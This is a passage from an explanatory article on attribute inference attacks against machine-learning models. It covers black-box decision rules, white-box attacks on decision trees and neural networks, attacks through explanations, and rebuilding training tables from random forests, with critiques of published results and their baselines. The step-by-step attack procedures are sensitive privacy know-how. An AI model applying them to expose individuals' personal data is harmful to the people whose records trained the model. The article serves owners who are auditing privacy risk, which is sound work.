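Suppose a synthetic version of the survey has three less happily married, college-educated men who all say "yes", and two very happily married, school-educated men who both say "no". It also has two women with identical keys but different answers, whom TCAP ignores. The real people matching the first group are Ben, Dev and Femi, so those three synthetic records each score 2/3. Hugo and Jonas match the second group, so those two synthetic records each score 1. The average is 0.8, but only 0.67 for the "yes" guesses. As with ordinary CAP, easy guesses about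 the common answer can dominate the average.

CAP scores also need a sensible baseline. One measure in SDV divides the protection from the synthetic data by the protection from completely random data and caps the result at 1. For a yes/no attribute, the random baseline is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If a synthetic table revealed only that 80% of people said "no", the average CAP would be 0.68. Protection, taken as one minus that average, would be 0.32, giving a score of 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. A reader might mistake this for a substantial leak, although the attacker has learned only the marginal distribution.

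### A memorisation test and a common scale

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock proposed a fuller set of scores in *SoK* (June 2026), a study of attacks on synthetic and anonymised tables. (*SoK* stands for "systematisation of knowledge", and the 2025 review mentioned earlier has the same title.) They did not attack trained models, but a model's owner can score attacks on it in the same way.

The first measure is a form of accuracy that gives more weight to rare values. Each correct guess counts for the size of the training set divided by the number of people in it who have that value. The score is the total weight of the correct guesses divided by the maximum possible total. In the example of 1,000 people, a correct "yes" counts for 5 and a correct "no" for 1.25. Always guessing "no" and always guessing "yes" both score 50%, while the informed attacker scores 58%.

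The weighted score is the average recall across an attribute's values, so it also suits attributes with more than two values. When Mehnaz and colleagues used the Fredrikson attack to infer which of four age groups each person in the steak survey belonged to, it guessed 30–44 for all 331 people. Its accuracy was 28%, but its weighted score would be 25%, the same as for any constant guess. The weighting has a drawback for attributes with many values. If only one person has a particular value, guessing it correctly adds as much to the score as guessing correctly for all of the hundreds of people who share another value.

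*SoK* tests for memorisation using attribute advantage, with weighted accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy. It applies the test to synthetic data generators trained on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, with income as the sensitive attribute.

| Generator | Score on training records | Score on outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop, a statistical method that builds records column by column | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
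| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |

An owner who measured the attack only on outsiders would rate the two generators as equally risky, and one who measured it only on training records would see that TabDDPM was more exposed but not why. The gap between training records and outsiders suggests that TabDDPM had memorised individuals, while almost all of the attack's success on Synthpop came from general patterns. Small gaps need more care, because the researchers could not distinguish another generator's 2.3-point gap from zero.

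Attribute attacks and membership inference can be measured on a common scale. The attacker tries to reconstruct a candidate's hidden attributes and uses the quality of the reconstruction as a membership score, on the theory that people in the training data are easier to reconstruct. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random training record gets a higher score than a random outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

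One release of the Adult dataset used cell suppression, which removes records with rare combinations of attributes and publishes the rest unchanged. The attribute attack had an AUC of 0.65 on this release, while a dedicated membership attack had 0.97. Both were close to 0.5 on releases protected by differential privacy. The two kinds of attack ranked the releases in much the same order but often flagged different people. For TabDDPM, 3,269 of 10,000 training records were above the median on one score and below it on the other. A data owner who has tested only for membership inference can't assume that everyone with a low score is also safe from attribute inference.

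### The legal yardstick

None of these scores has an agreed legal threshold. *SoK* acknowledges that its own score does not yet correspond to the test of identifiability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That test matters because the regulation does not apply to anonymous information.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, named three risks in its Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques: someone might single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person. The opinion defines inference as deducing an attribute from other attributes with significant probability, which is close to a definition of attribute inference, but gives no figure for "significant". A PPV compared with the base rate is probably the most direct evidence of this last risk, because it shows how far someone could trust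 a guess about a particular person.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, says that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and asks national authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, including by probabilistic means, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can ask for documentation of how the developer limited the risk and tested the model against attacks, including attribute inference, membership inference and model inversion.

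The 2014 definition of inference does not depend on whether the person was in the data, so the gain over imputation fits it better than attribute advantage does. Although Opinion 28/2024 focuses on people whose data trained the model, reporting attribute advantage alone would still be a mistake. In the warfarin attack, attribute advantage for the VKORC1 gene was small, yet the guesses about patients in the training data were much better than always naming the most common variant.

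## Testing a model that only answers queries

With a baseline and a measure chosen, the owner can start attacking the model. The first attacks to try need only black-box access, since any customer could run them. They share a procedure:

1. Take a person's known attributes and true label.
2. Make one copy of the record for each possible value of the sensitive attribute.
3. Send every copy to the model.
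4. Compare the answers with the true label and choose a value.

Ben's marriage is less than very happy, and his real film answer was "yes". The model labelled his "yes" copy "less happy" with a score of 0.65 and his "no" copy "very happy" with a score of 0.55. The published attacks differ mainly in how they turn these results into a guess.

### Four decision rules

The Fredrikson attack multiplies an error rate by a marginal probability. For each candidate value t, the attacker computes

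score(t) = Pr[t] × C[y, y′(t)]

and picks the value with the highest score. Here y is the true label, y′(t) is the label the model returns when the attacker fills in t, and C[y, y′] is the entry in the model's confusion matrix for how often people with true label y receive label y′. The formula in Fredrikson and colleagues also multiplies in the marginal probabilities of the known attributes. Those are the same for every candidate, so they matter only if some of the other attributes are missing too.

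The invented model labels 60% of less happy people correctly and mislabels the other 40% as very happy. Ben's scores are therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for "no". The attacker wrongly guesses "no", even though only "yes" produced the right label. When both copies get the same label, both scores are multiplied by the same rate, so the attacker always picks the more common value.

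Jayaraman and Evans object that this rule treats the attributes as independent. They would replace Pr[t] with the probability of t given everything else known about the person. In the larger outside survey imagined earlier, two thirds of college-educated men said "yes", which changes Ben's scores to 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for "yes" and 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.13 for "no". The attacker now guesses Ben's answer correctly, but would have done so from the outside survey alone.

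Yeom and colleagues use a membership test instead. The attacker checks whether each completed copy looks like a training record and discards the copies that fail. If more than one passes, the attacker picks the most common value among them, which requires knowing the marginal distribution. If every copy fails, the attacker makes no guess. A simple test is whether the model's confidence in the true label exceeds a threshold, which the attacker can set from the model's average training error if the owner has published it. If the threshold is 0.6, Ben's "yes" copy passes with 0.65 and his "no" copy fails with 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the guess is "yes". If the threshold were 0.4, both would pass and the guess would be "no", the more common value.

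The premise of the confidence-score attack is that the model is more likely to be right, and more confident, when it sees the value it saw in training. Mehnaz and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Values for which the model predicts the true label | The attacker picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly one | that value |
| 2 | more than one | whichever of them has the highest confidence score |
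| 3 | none | the value with the lowest confidence score |

Ben falls into case 1, so the guess is "yes". Case 3 assumes that the model is less confident in a wrong prediction when the query contains the true value.

If the model has only two possible labels, the three cases reduce to one rule, which is to pick the value that makes the model most confident in the true label, because low confidence in the wrong label means high confidence in the right one. The simpler attack that Jayaraman and Evans tested uses this rule. On Census19, where the model predicts one of two income bands, the two attacks were equally accurate. On Texas-100X, which has 100 possible procedures, the simpler attack was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate.

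In the label-only attack, the attacker runs the shared procedure on many people and keeps those in case 1, where only one value gives the right label. The attacker assumes that this value is the true one and trains a second model on these records to predict the sensitive attribute from the known attributes and the label. The attacker then uses this model to guess the attribute for everyone. The attack doesn't use confidence scores, so rounding or hiding them is no defence. But as Kabir and colleagues point out, the attacker has to know the other attributes of the entire target dataset, while the confidence-score attack needs them only for the person under attack.

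Suppose four of the ten respondents fall into case 1. Only "yes" gives the right label for Ben and Femi, and only "no" does for Ana and Jonas. The attacker cannot tell that the "yes" inferred for Femi is wrong. The simplest pattern in these four records is that less happy people said "yes" and very happy people said "no", so a second model that learns this pattern will guess "yes" for Ben.

| Attack | Ben with "yes" | Ben with "no" | Guess |
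|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | "no" |
| Membership test, threshold 0.6 | 0.65, passes | 0.45, fails | "yes" |
| Confidence-score | right label | wrong label | "yes" |
| Label-only | right label | wrong label | "yes", from the second model |

Three of the four attacks guess Ben's answer correctly. But the second model in the label-only attack would also guess "yes" for Dev, Femi, Greta and Iris, because their marriages are less happy too. Of those four, only Dev said "yes". After twenty queries, the attacker has a rule that uses only the label.

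### How far a membership test can go

Yeom and colleagues tested their membership rule on records of 4,819 warfarin patients, comparing patients inside and outside the training data over 100 random splits. They were surprised that it had a larger attribute advantage than the error-times-marginal rule, since it was designed to infer membership rather than attributes. The advantage grew as the models overfitted more.

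*On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) tested five membership attacks and three attribute inference attacks on three public datasets, and found that a model can be vulnerable to membership inference without being vulnerable to attribute inference. A membership test may easily tell Ben's record from a stranger's, but to infer his film answer, it has to tell his record from a copy that differs in a single cell. The tests failed at that. They could only support approximate inference, meaning a value close to the true one, which might still expose someone's income but doesn't work for yes/no questions.

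These results are compatible if the warfarin attack succeeded because a gene can change the predicted dose a lot. An owner who has already run membership tests therefore can't use those results to tell whether the risk of attribute inference is high or low.

### Results on the General Social Survey

Mehnaz and colleagues compared the Fredrikson attack with two of their own on models they trained with BigML. For the GSS they built a decision tree and a neural network. The base rate for "yes" in the training data was 19.8%.

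| Target model | Attack | "Yes" guesses | PPV | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fredrikson | 640 | 20.5% | 4.3% | 0.003 |
| Decision tree | Confidence-score | 5,863 | 25.4% | 49.4% | 0.111 |
| Decision tree | Label-only | 8,435 | 21.1% | 59.1% | 0.037 |
| Neural network | Fredrikson | 6 | 16.7% | 0.03% | −0.002 |
| Neural network | Confidence-score | 5,372 | 22.6% | 40.2% | 0.051 |
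| Neural network | Label-only | 5,428 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 0.052 |

The newer attacks find far more of the people who said "yes", mostly because they guess "yes" far more often. In the best result, an attacker guesses "yes" for 5,863 people and is wrong for about three quarters of them, compared with about four fifths if the attacker had picked people at random. Mehnaz and colleagues write that their attacks significantly outperform the older one. This is true of recall and MCC, but an attacker would learn little about any particular person from these guesses.

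The Fredrikson attack did badly partly because of the decision tree's confusion matrix. The tree labels 84% of "pretty happy" people "very happy" and gets only 16% of them right. If it would label a pretty happy person "very happy" when the film answer is "yes" and "pretty happy" when it is "no", the scores are 0.198 × 0.84 ≈ 0.17 for "yes" and 0.802 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13 for "no". The attacker therefore picks "yes", which makes the model wrong. This is how the rule is designed to work, since the model usually mislabels such people, but the guess carries little information about the film answer.

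The more basic problem for all three attacks is that the models had hardly learned anything. Predicting "very happy" for everyone would be right for 64.4% of the training records, while the decision tree was right for 66.3% and the neural network for 64.2%. When the inputs barely help a model predict the label, an attacker can't infer much about them from the label.

Attacks should work best in Case 1, and the attacker can tell who is in it. On the decision tree, Case 1 contained 2,387 people, 14.8% of whom had said "yes". The confidence-score attack had a PPV of 23.9% among them, a small gain over the base rate. On the neural network, Case 1 contained 1,011 people, 22.4% of whom had said "yes", and the PPV was 23.2%, so there was almost no gain.

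Mehnaz and colleagues also ran the attacks on the GSS and Adult records they had held out of training, and the attacks were equally effective. The models therefore mostly leaked general patterns that also hold outside the training data.

### The steak survey

The results were much more dramatic on the FiveThirtyEight survey. Mehnaz and colleagues trained a decision tree on data from 331 respondents to predict how they like their steak, then tried to infer which of four age groups each respondent was in.

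| Attack | Right out of 331 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson | 93 | 28.1% |
| Label-only | 133 | 40.2% |
| Confidence-score | 156 | 47.1% |

The Fredrikson attack assigned everyone to the 30–44 age group. For 75 people, only one age group made the model predict the right steak preference. The label-only attack inferred the correct age group for 72 of them (96%).

The confidence-score attack made 63 more correct guesses than the Fredrikson attack, 49 of them about those 75 people. It guessed correctly for 84 of the other 256 (33%). The label-only attack guessed correctly for 61 (24%), which is less than the 28% an attacker would get by putting all 256 in their most common age group. The attacker can be nearly certain about 23% of the respondents, knows which ones they are, and can ignore the rest. An overall accuracy of 40% does not show this because it averages over all respondents.

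This probably happened because the tree had memorised its training data. It predicted the steak preferences of its own 331 respondents with 96.4% accuracy. A neural network trained on the same data reached 34.4%, less than the 38.7% from always predicting "medium rare", so there may be little general pattern to learn. To fit almost everyone anyway, the tree must have branches that each cover very few people. Changing a person's age then sends their record down a branch fitted to someone else, and the prediction is wrong.

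Mehnaz and colleagues could not measure this directly because the survey was too small to leave anyone out of the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues had measured it on the same survey, treating the answer about cheating on a partner as the sensitive attribute. Against the tree published on BigML, their black-box attack had a precision of 85.7% and found 21.1% of those who admitted cheating, so the older attack is sometimes useful. When they trained their own trees on half of the data, their black-box and white-box attacks both did much better on people in that half than on the rest, with precision up to 70 percentage points higher.

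An owner should therefore count how many people fall into case 1 and check the attacker's accuracy on them separately. Near-perfect accuracy on the model's own training data is a reason to expect the attack to work well on this group.

### The Adult data and the income rule

On the Adult census data, the target model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person is married. Mehnaz and colleagues removed a column that lists people as husbands and wives because it would have revealed who was married. Of the 35,222 people in the training data, 48% were married, so always guessing "single" is right for 52% of them.

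The confidence-score attack on the decision tree was 70.3% accurate and had an MCC of 0.44, far above any on the GSS. Mehnaz and colleagues conclude that releasing the Adult models would give an attacker a significant advantage. They compare the attacks with always guessing the most common value and with guessing at random. Neither baseline uses the person's income, which all the attacks assume the attacker knows.

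Their breakdown of the results by income makes it possible to test a fairer baseline. Adding up the right and wrong guesses in each income band gives the number of married and single people in it:

| | Married | Single | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 7,565 | 1,208 | 8,773 |
| $50,000 or less | 9,328 | 17,121 | 26,449 |

An attacker could guess "married" for everyone who earns over $50,000 and "single" for everyone else, without ever querying the model. These guesses would be right for 7,565 + 17,121 = 24,686 of the 35,222 people, or 70.09%.

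| Method | Right out of 35,222 | Accuracy | Compared with the income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule, no model | 24,686 | 70.09% | |
| Confidence-score, decision tree | 24,749 | 70.27% | 63 more |
| Label-only, decision tree | 24,706 | 70.14% | 20 more |
| Confidence-score, neural network | 24,629 | 69.93% | 57 fewer |
| Label-only, neural network | 24,686 | 70.09% | the same |

The results match because the confidence-score attack picks whichever value makes the model most confident in the true label. If there are two possible labels and being married raises the model's estimate of the chance of a high income for everybody, the attacker will guess "married" for every high earner and "single" for every low earner, whatever else the record contains. The attack on the decision tree departed from the income rule for only 325 people. It was right about 194 of them and wrong about 131,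 which accounts for its 63 extra correct guesses.

The label-only attack also ends up guessing from income, but it does so by training a second model. In nearly all case 1 records, the value that fits is "married" for high earners and "single" for low earners, so the second model learns to rely on income. Against the neural network, income accounted for 100% of attribute importance in the second model, and the counts of right and wrong guesses were identical to those of the income rule.

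So the Adult experiment does not show that the models expose people's marital status. The confidence-score attack is about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "single", and the income rule accounts for all but 0.2 of those points. The attacker learns only the direction of the link between income and marriage from the model, which anyone could guess or look up. For a model trained on rare medical data, the direction of a link might be new information, but the same attack would then reveal one fact about a population rather than thousands of facts about individuals.

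The experiment doesn't show that the models are safe, either. Kabir and colleagues' ideal imputation, which also used the other columns, correctly inferred marital status for 74.5% of people in their own test on Adult. There was therefore more to learn about marital status than these attacks extracted, and a better attack might get some of it from the model.

The check takes little enough computation to run on every model. The owner finds the most common sensitive value for each true label, guesses that value for everyone with the label, and scores the guesses the same way as the attack's. If the two scores are close, the attack probably reveals little beyond what the label already does.

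### Missing attributes

A real attacker may not know every other column. In that case, the attacker can extend the confidence-score attack by trying every combination of the missing values and counting how often each candidate for the sensitive attribute gives the right label. If the attacker didn't know Ben's education, they would need four queries instead of two. If "yes" gave the right label with both "school" and "college", and "no" gave it with only one, the attacker would guess "yes". When the counts are equal, the attacker adds up the confidence scores and chooses much as in cases 2 and 3.

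The price is a rapid rise in queries. Mehnaz and colleagues counted them for Adult:

| Missing attributes | Queries per person | Queries for all 35,222 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 70,444 |
| Sex | 4 | 140,888 |
| Occupation | 28 | 986,216 |
| Capital gain | 240 | 8,453,280 |
| Occupation and capital gain | 3,360 | 118,345,920 |

A query limit could stop an attacker from working through the whole table with two columns missing. It would do little to protect a single victim whose record the attacker knows well, because two queries look like ordinary use.

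The label-only attack needs no extra queries for an incomplete record, because the attacker can give the record to the second model, which is already trained. When that model reaches a test on a missing attribute, it stops and uses the best prediction available at that point. Mehnaz and colleagues removed up to nine attributes from the Adult records, and the attack hardly got worse. The confidence-score attack also remained effective with one or two missing.

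They take this as a sign that the attacks are more practical than people had assumed. The income rule suggests a less alarming explanation: the attack ignores nine columns, so it loses nothing when they are missing. Income had 90.4% of the importance in the second model trained against the decision tree, and the attacker still knew everyone's income in all of these tests. A more demanding test would hide the label, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to learn.

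### Attributes with many values

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of possible values. An age attribute with four possible values takes four queries per person, or 1,324 for the steak survey. For a continuous attribute such as income, the attacker can divide the range into bands and try one value from each, but this recovers only the band.

Attackers can also infer two attributes at once. Mehnaz and colleagues inferred both age group and alcohol use in the steak survey by leaving one blank while trying each value of the other, which takes 4 + 2 = 6 queries per person. The confidence-score attack's accuracy on age fell slightly, from 47.1% to 44.7%. Trying every combination would take 4 × 2 = 8 queries, and each further attribute multiplies that total by its number of possible values. This is why Fredrikson and colleagues restrict the method to a few attributes with few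 values each.

Ignoring how common each value is also reduces accuracy more when an attribute has more values. In an extreme case, the confidence-score attack was only 6% accurate on race in Census19. It picked whichever of seven values best fit the model's output, and could pick a rare value as easily as a common one. When Jayaraman and Evans multiplied the model's confidence in the true label by the imputed probability of each value, accuracy on race rose to 83%. This combination was the most accurate method in all four of their tests, 1 to 5 percentage points ahead of imputation alone. A strong black-box test should include it, since an attacker with outside data has no reason not to use that data.

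### Tables with many columns

Mehnaz and colleagues tested only tables with few columns. They say attribute inference is not a realistic threat when a table has many columns, because the model's prediction is then likely to depend very little on any one column.

Yeom and colleagues' analysis of a simple case shows how this works. Suppose the sensitive attribute has two equally common values, and switching between them changes a numerical prediction by τ. The model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An attacker who picks the value that brings the prediction closer to the truth is right with probability

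Φ(τ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. An overfitted model has a smaller σ for people in its training data than for others. If σ is 1 mg of a drug inside the training data and 2 mg outside, the attacker does as follows:

| Change in predicted dose, τ | Right about people in the training data | Right about others | Attribute advantage |
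|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mg | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 2 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 10 mg | almost 100% | 99% | under 1 point |

In the top row, the attribute has little influence on the model's output, and the attacker's guesses are about as accurate as a coin toss. In the bottom row, the attribute has so much influence that the attacker is right about nearly everyone. Attribute advantage is therefore close to zero where exposure is greatest.

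Yeom and colleagues tested attacks on a very wide table of film ratings. They took 2,416 Netflix users who had rated a particular *Dragon Ball Z* title and trained models to predict that rating from whether each user had rated each of 17,769 other titles. None of their attacks could effectively infer whether a user had rated a given title among those others.

The number of columns is only a rough guide, though, because one column can dominate a wide table, as a gene might in a dosing model. The owner can directly measure how much the model depends on the sensitive attribute by switching it in every record and checking how much the output changes. If the output doesn't change at all, the Fredrikson and confidence-score attacks have nothing to compare. An average over the whole table will hide a handful of people whose outputs change a lot.

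## Testing what weights, explanations and stored records add

A black-box attacker can only change an input and see the output, but many model owners release more. A hospital may publish a whole model, or a lender may explain each decision. Some newer systems keep the original records and use them for every prediction.

### Decision trees that show their counts

Anyone who downloads a decision tree from BigML gets its rules and the number of training records that followed each branch. The 2015 white-box attack by Fredrikson and colleagues uses those counts. The attacker finds every branch that fits the person's known attributes, then compares how many training records lie on the branches for each possible value of the sensitive attribute.

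Suppose a tree sends college-educated men down one path and then splits them by their film answer. Two training records, Ben's and Dev's, took the "yes" branch, and Femi's took the "no" branch. The attacker can see that two of the three men said "yes". But the attack also takes the marginal distribution into account, which favours "no" by four to one, so the scores are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for "yes" and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for "no". The attacker guesses "yes" only when the "yes" records outnumber the "no" records by more than four to one. (The formula printed in the paper has the same sum above and below the line, which would cancel the counts out, so this is the likeliest reading of it.)

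The results on the two published trees reflect that caution. For comparison, the last row shows a tree trained on the original data to predict the sensitive answer directly.

| | Cheated on partner: precision | Recall | X-rated film: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| White-box attack | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Tree trained to predict the answer | 100% | 98.6% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

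About 57 of the 332 people in the steak survey had admitted cheating. Both attacks identified 12 of them, but the black-box attack also flagged two people who had not. On the General Social Survey, the white-box attack identified only about 20 of the roughly 3,200 people who had said "yes", with no false positives. Its overall accuracy was 80.3%, about the same as always guessing "no".

The perfect precision applies to people whose records trained the tree. As the previous section described, both attacks were far less precise for people outside the training data, so the counts mostly expose memorised records. The white-box attack takes about six milliseconds per person and runs on the attacker's own computer, where the model's owner can't limit or log queries.

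### Reading the neurons of a network

A neural network has no branches to count. It passes each input through layers of units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation. The networks that Jayaraman and Evans attacked had two layers of 256 neurons. Their white-box attack looks for the neurons whose activations best separate people who have the sensitive value from people who don't. To find Hispanic patients in Texas-100X, the attacker does the following:

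1. Collect outside records of patients whose ethnicity is known.
2. Set the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, including those of patients who are not Hispanic.
3. Run the records through the model and note every neuron's activation.
4. For each neuron, calculate the correlation between its activation and whether the patient really is Hispanic. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
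5. Set each target's ethnicity to "Hispanic", run the record, and average the ten activations, giving more weight to neurons with higher correlations.
6. Guess "Hispanic" for everyone whose average exceeds a threshold, or for the 100 people with the highest averages.

The second step is needed because the attacker doesn't know the targets' ethnicity and has to fill in a value. Using the same value for every record makes the outside records comparable with the targets'. The best single neuron had a correlation of only 0.39, so no neuron gives a strong signal on its own.

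The PPV for the top 100 guesses, by the number of outside records, was:

| | Texas, 5,000 | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census19, 5,000 | Census19, 500 | Census19, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Neurons multiplied by imputation | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Decision tree combining the two | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

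With only 50 outside records, the attacker is right about half the time on Texas patients, compared with 24% of the time for imputation and a base rate of 28%. With 5,000 records, imputation does about as well as the attack, without using the model.

On Census19, imputation had a PPV of 0.55 with 50 outside records but only 0.25 with 500. An imputer that gets worse with ten times as much data was probably badly trained, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.82 likely exaggerates how much the network leaked.

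Even when the attacker has 5,000 outside records, the weights can expose people whom imputation would miss. Out of 10,000 Texas candidates in each run, an average of 76 scored above 0.9 in the neuron attack although imputation put their chance of being Hispanic at 30% or less. About 39 of the 76 were Hispanic, and Jayaraman and Evans regard these people as the ones most harmed by the model's release. But the attacker can't tell them from the other 37, so each guess is right only about half the time. A better imputer might also have found some of them. The one trained on 5,000 records never gave anyone more than a 60% chance of being Hispanic, while one trained on 50,000 sometimes put the chance at 100%.

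Jayaraman and Evans caution that this may still be population inference, partly because most of the exposed people stayed exposed in the retraining test described earlier. The attack's design also supports this reading. The attacker fills in the same ethnicity for everyone, so the activations can differ only because the patients' other attributes differ. The attack is therefore a kind of imputation. It uses patterns the network learned from 50,000 patients, and 50 outside records are enough to find the neurons that encode them.

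### Explanations of individual predictions

A common kind of explanation gives each attribute a score for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. If the model is a simple weighted sum, anyone who sees the score can work out the attribute. Suppose answering "yes" to the film question adds 0.30 to a person's predicted chance of a less happy marriage, and 20% of people said "yes". One standard score, the Shapley value, multiplies that weight by the person's distance from the average:

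- "yes": 0.30 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.24
- "no": 0.30 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06

A report showing +0.24 next to "films" reveals the value the attacker is trying to infer. This puts the person described in the report at risk, even if their record was never in the training data.

The attacker can't request this report without entering the answer they want to learn. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, four of them about recovering records or attributes. They list five ways for an attacker to get an explanation. The service may return it with a prediction, or the attacker may estimate it from predictions alone. Someone may share, leak or steal another person's report. An insider may have access to the training process, or the owner may publish a simple model that approximates the whole original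 model. Withholding explanations from customers blocks only some of these routes.

In one attack from the review, the attacker submits their own inputs to learn how explanations vary with the input, then uses this to infer a victim's attributes from the victim's explanation report. The attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and recovered the attributes most important to the model's output more reliably than other attributes.

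In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested whether explanations reveal race and sex, using four datasets, one neural network design and four explanation methods. Their attacker has records of people whose race and sex are known, collects the target model's explanations for those records, and trains a second model to predict race or sex from an explanation. The target model's inputs included race and sex in half of the tests, and the researchers removed both columns before training for the other half.

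The averages below come from their results for each dataset. The figures for predictions alone are from an earlier attack with the same set-up.

| Average F1 | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute is an input: explanations | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Attribute is an input: predictions alone | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Attribute is not an input: explanations | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Attribute is not an input: predictions alone | 0.83 | 0.79 |

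Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are a greater risk than predictions, whether or not the sensitive attribute is an input to the model. The averages support this only when the attribute is an input; otherwise, explanations gave the attacker no advantage over predictions.

Some of the F1 scores are also no better than a constant guess. In the credit card data, about 60% of people seem to have been of the sex treated as the positive class, so guessing that sex for everyone would give an F1 score of 0.75. The attack on explanations scored between 0.72 and 0.74 when sex was not an input.

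Duddu and Boutet explain that a model can indicate someone's race without receiving it, because other attributes act as proxies. They also argue that the model had memorised private information, since race and sex had almost no correlation with the other attributes. But a network cannot memorise a column that was missing from its training data, and several attributes together can predict race even if each one predicts it poorly alone. In these tests, the explanation depended only on the model and on attributes the attacker had entered, so the attack was population inference. Duddu and Boutet did not compare it with imputation from the same attributes, which is the natural baseline. Removing a sensitive column therefore doesn't stop anyone from guessing its values, but the explanations may add little to those guesses.

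Some explanations reveal the model itself. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as a slightly higher income on a loan application. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses these explanations to build copies of decision trees and random forests that make exactly the same predictions as the originals. The copies do not include the counts of training records, which are the most revealing part of a forest.

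### Rebuilding the training table from a random forest

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. The popular library scikit-learn stores the number of training records of each class that reached each branching point and endpoint of every tree. Each tree summarises the same training table differently, and an attacker can combine the summaries.

Two small trees trained on the invented survey are enough to show this. The first splits people by film answer, then splits those who said "no" by sex:

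| Endpoint of the first tree | Less happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2 | 0 |
| "no", man | 1 | 2 |
| "no", woman | 2 | 3 |

The second splits them by sex, then by education:

| Endpoint of the second tree | Less happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|
| man, college | 3 | 0 |
| man, school | 0 | 2 |
| woman, college | 1 | 1 |
| woman, school | 1 | 2 |

According to the second tree, the data contains three less happily married men, all college-educated. The first tree shows only one such man answering "no", so the other two must have said "yes". The same reasoning fills in every other row, and only one table of sex, education, marriage and film answers fits both trees. The table has no names, but an attacker who knows Ben's other attributes can look for rows that match him.

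Real forests have too many counts to work through by hand. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying many conditions at once. They trained forests on samples of 100 records from each of three datasets: Florida criminal records, Adult and credit card customers. Each dataset had between 15 and 22 attributes, all of them yes/no columns. The attacker had the forest and knew which values each attribute could take.

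The results depended on a training option called bagging, which gives each tree its own random sample of the records. Some records appear several times in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. Without bagging, the solver rebuilt all three tables perfectly from the largest and deepest forests, averaging under four minutes for 100 trees. With bagging, it recovered most of the data, but the error stopped falling as the forest grew. Bagging means the attacker can't tell whether a count of two is two different records or one record counted twice. For forests of 100 bagged trees with no depth limit, the solver also ran out of time without an answer in one of five runs on Adult and four of five on the credit card data.

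A perfect reconstruction shows memorisation because it recovers the actual rows. The results with bagging are harder to judge because Ferry and colleagues compared them with an attacker who fills in the table at random. An attacker who knew the marginal distributions would do better than that, so some of what the solver recovered may be common values that such an attacker could guess.

The attack is most worrying for small datasets, such as those from clinical studies. Ferry and colleagues report that it also works on much larger tables, with running time growing roughly with the square of the number of records, but they acknowledge that scale still limits it. For numerical attributes such as age, it recovers only the interval between two of the forest's splits in which the value lies. An attacker who already knows some of the columns makes fewer errors on the rest, so the attack can also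 be used for attribute inference. Ferry and colleagues leave open whether it would work on a forest published without its counts.

### Models that consult records when they predict

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, a tabular foundation model can use a new dataset to make predictions without changing its weights. A developer first trains one large model on many different tables, often artificial ones. To predict marital happiness, a user then gives it complete survey rows, called the context, and a new row whose marriage entry is blank. The model fills in the blank by comparing the new row with the context.

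Personal records may be in such a system's context, or the owner may have used them earlier for fine-tuning, which is further training to improve the model on a particular kind of table. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) tested whether the weights retain fine-tuning records when the user controls the context.

Normally the context would hide any memorisation, because the model can infer a good answer from the rows it contains. The researchers therefore used contexts that favoured neither answer. To test Ben's record, they would supply two copies of his row, one labelled "very happy" and the other "less happy", and ask for his label. A consistent preference for the right label suggests that the model retained something from fine-tuning. They repeated this with 48 variations of the context and subtracted the score of the original model, which had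 never seen the record, so that rows with easily guessed labels would not look memorised.

The test covered one model, ConTextTab, on ten tasks such as predicting product prices and beer ratings. In eight tasks, at least one training set-up left a detectable signal. The highest AUC was 0.67, against 0.5 for chance. On beer ratings the AUC was only 0.59, yet the test found 49% of the fine-tuning records while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

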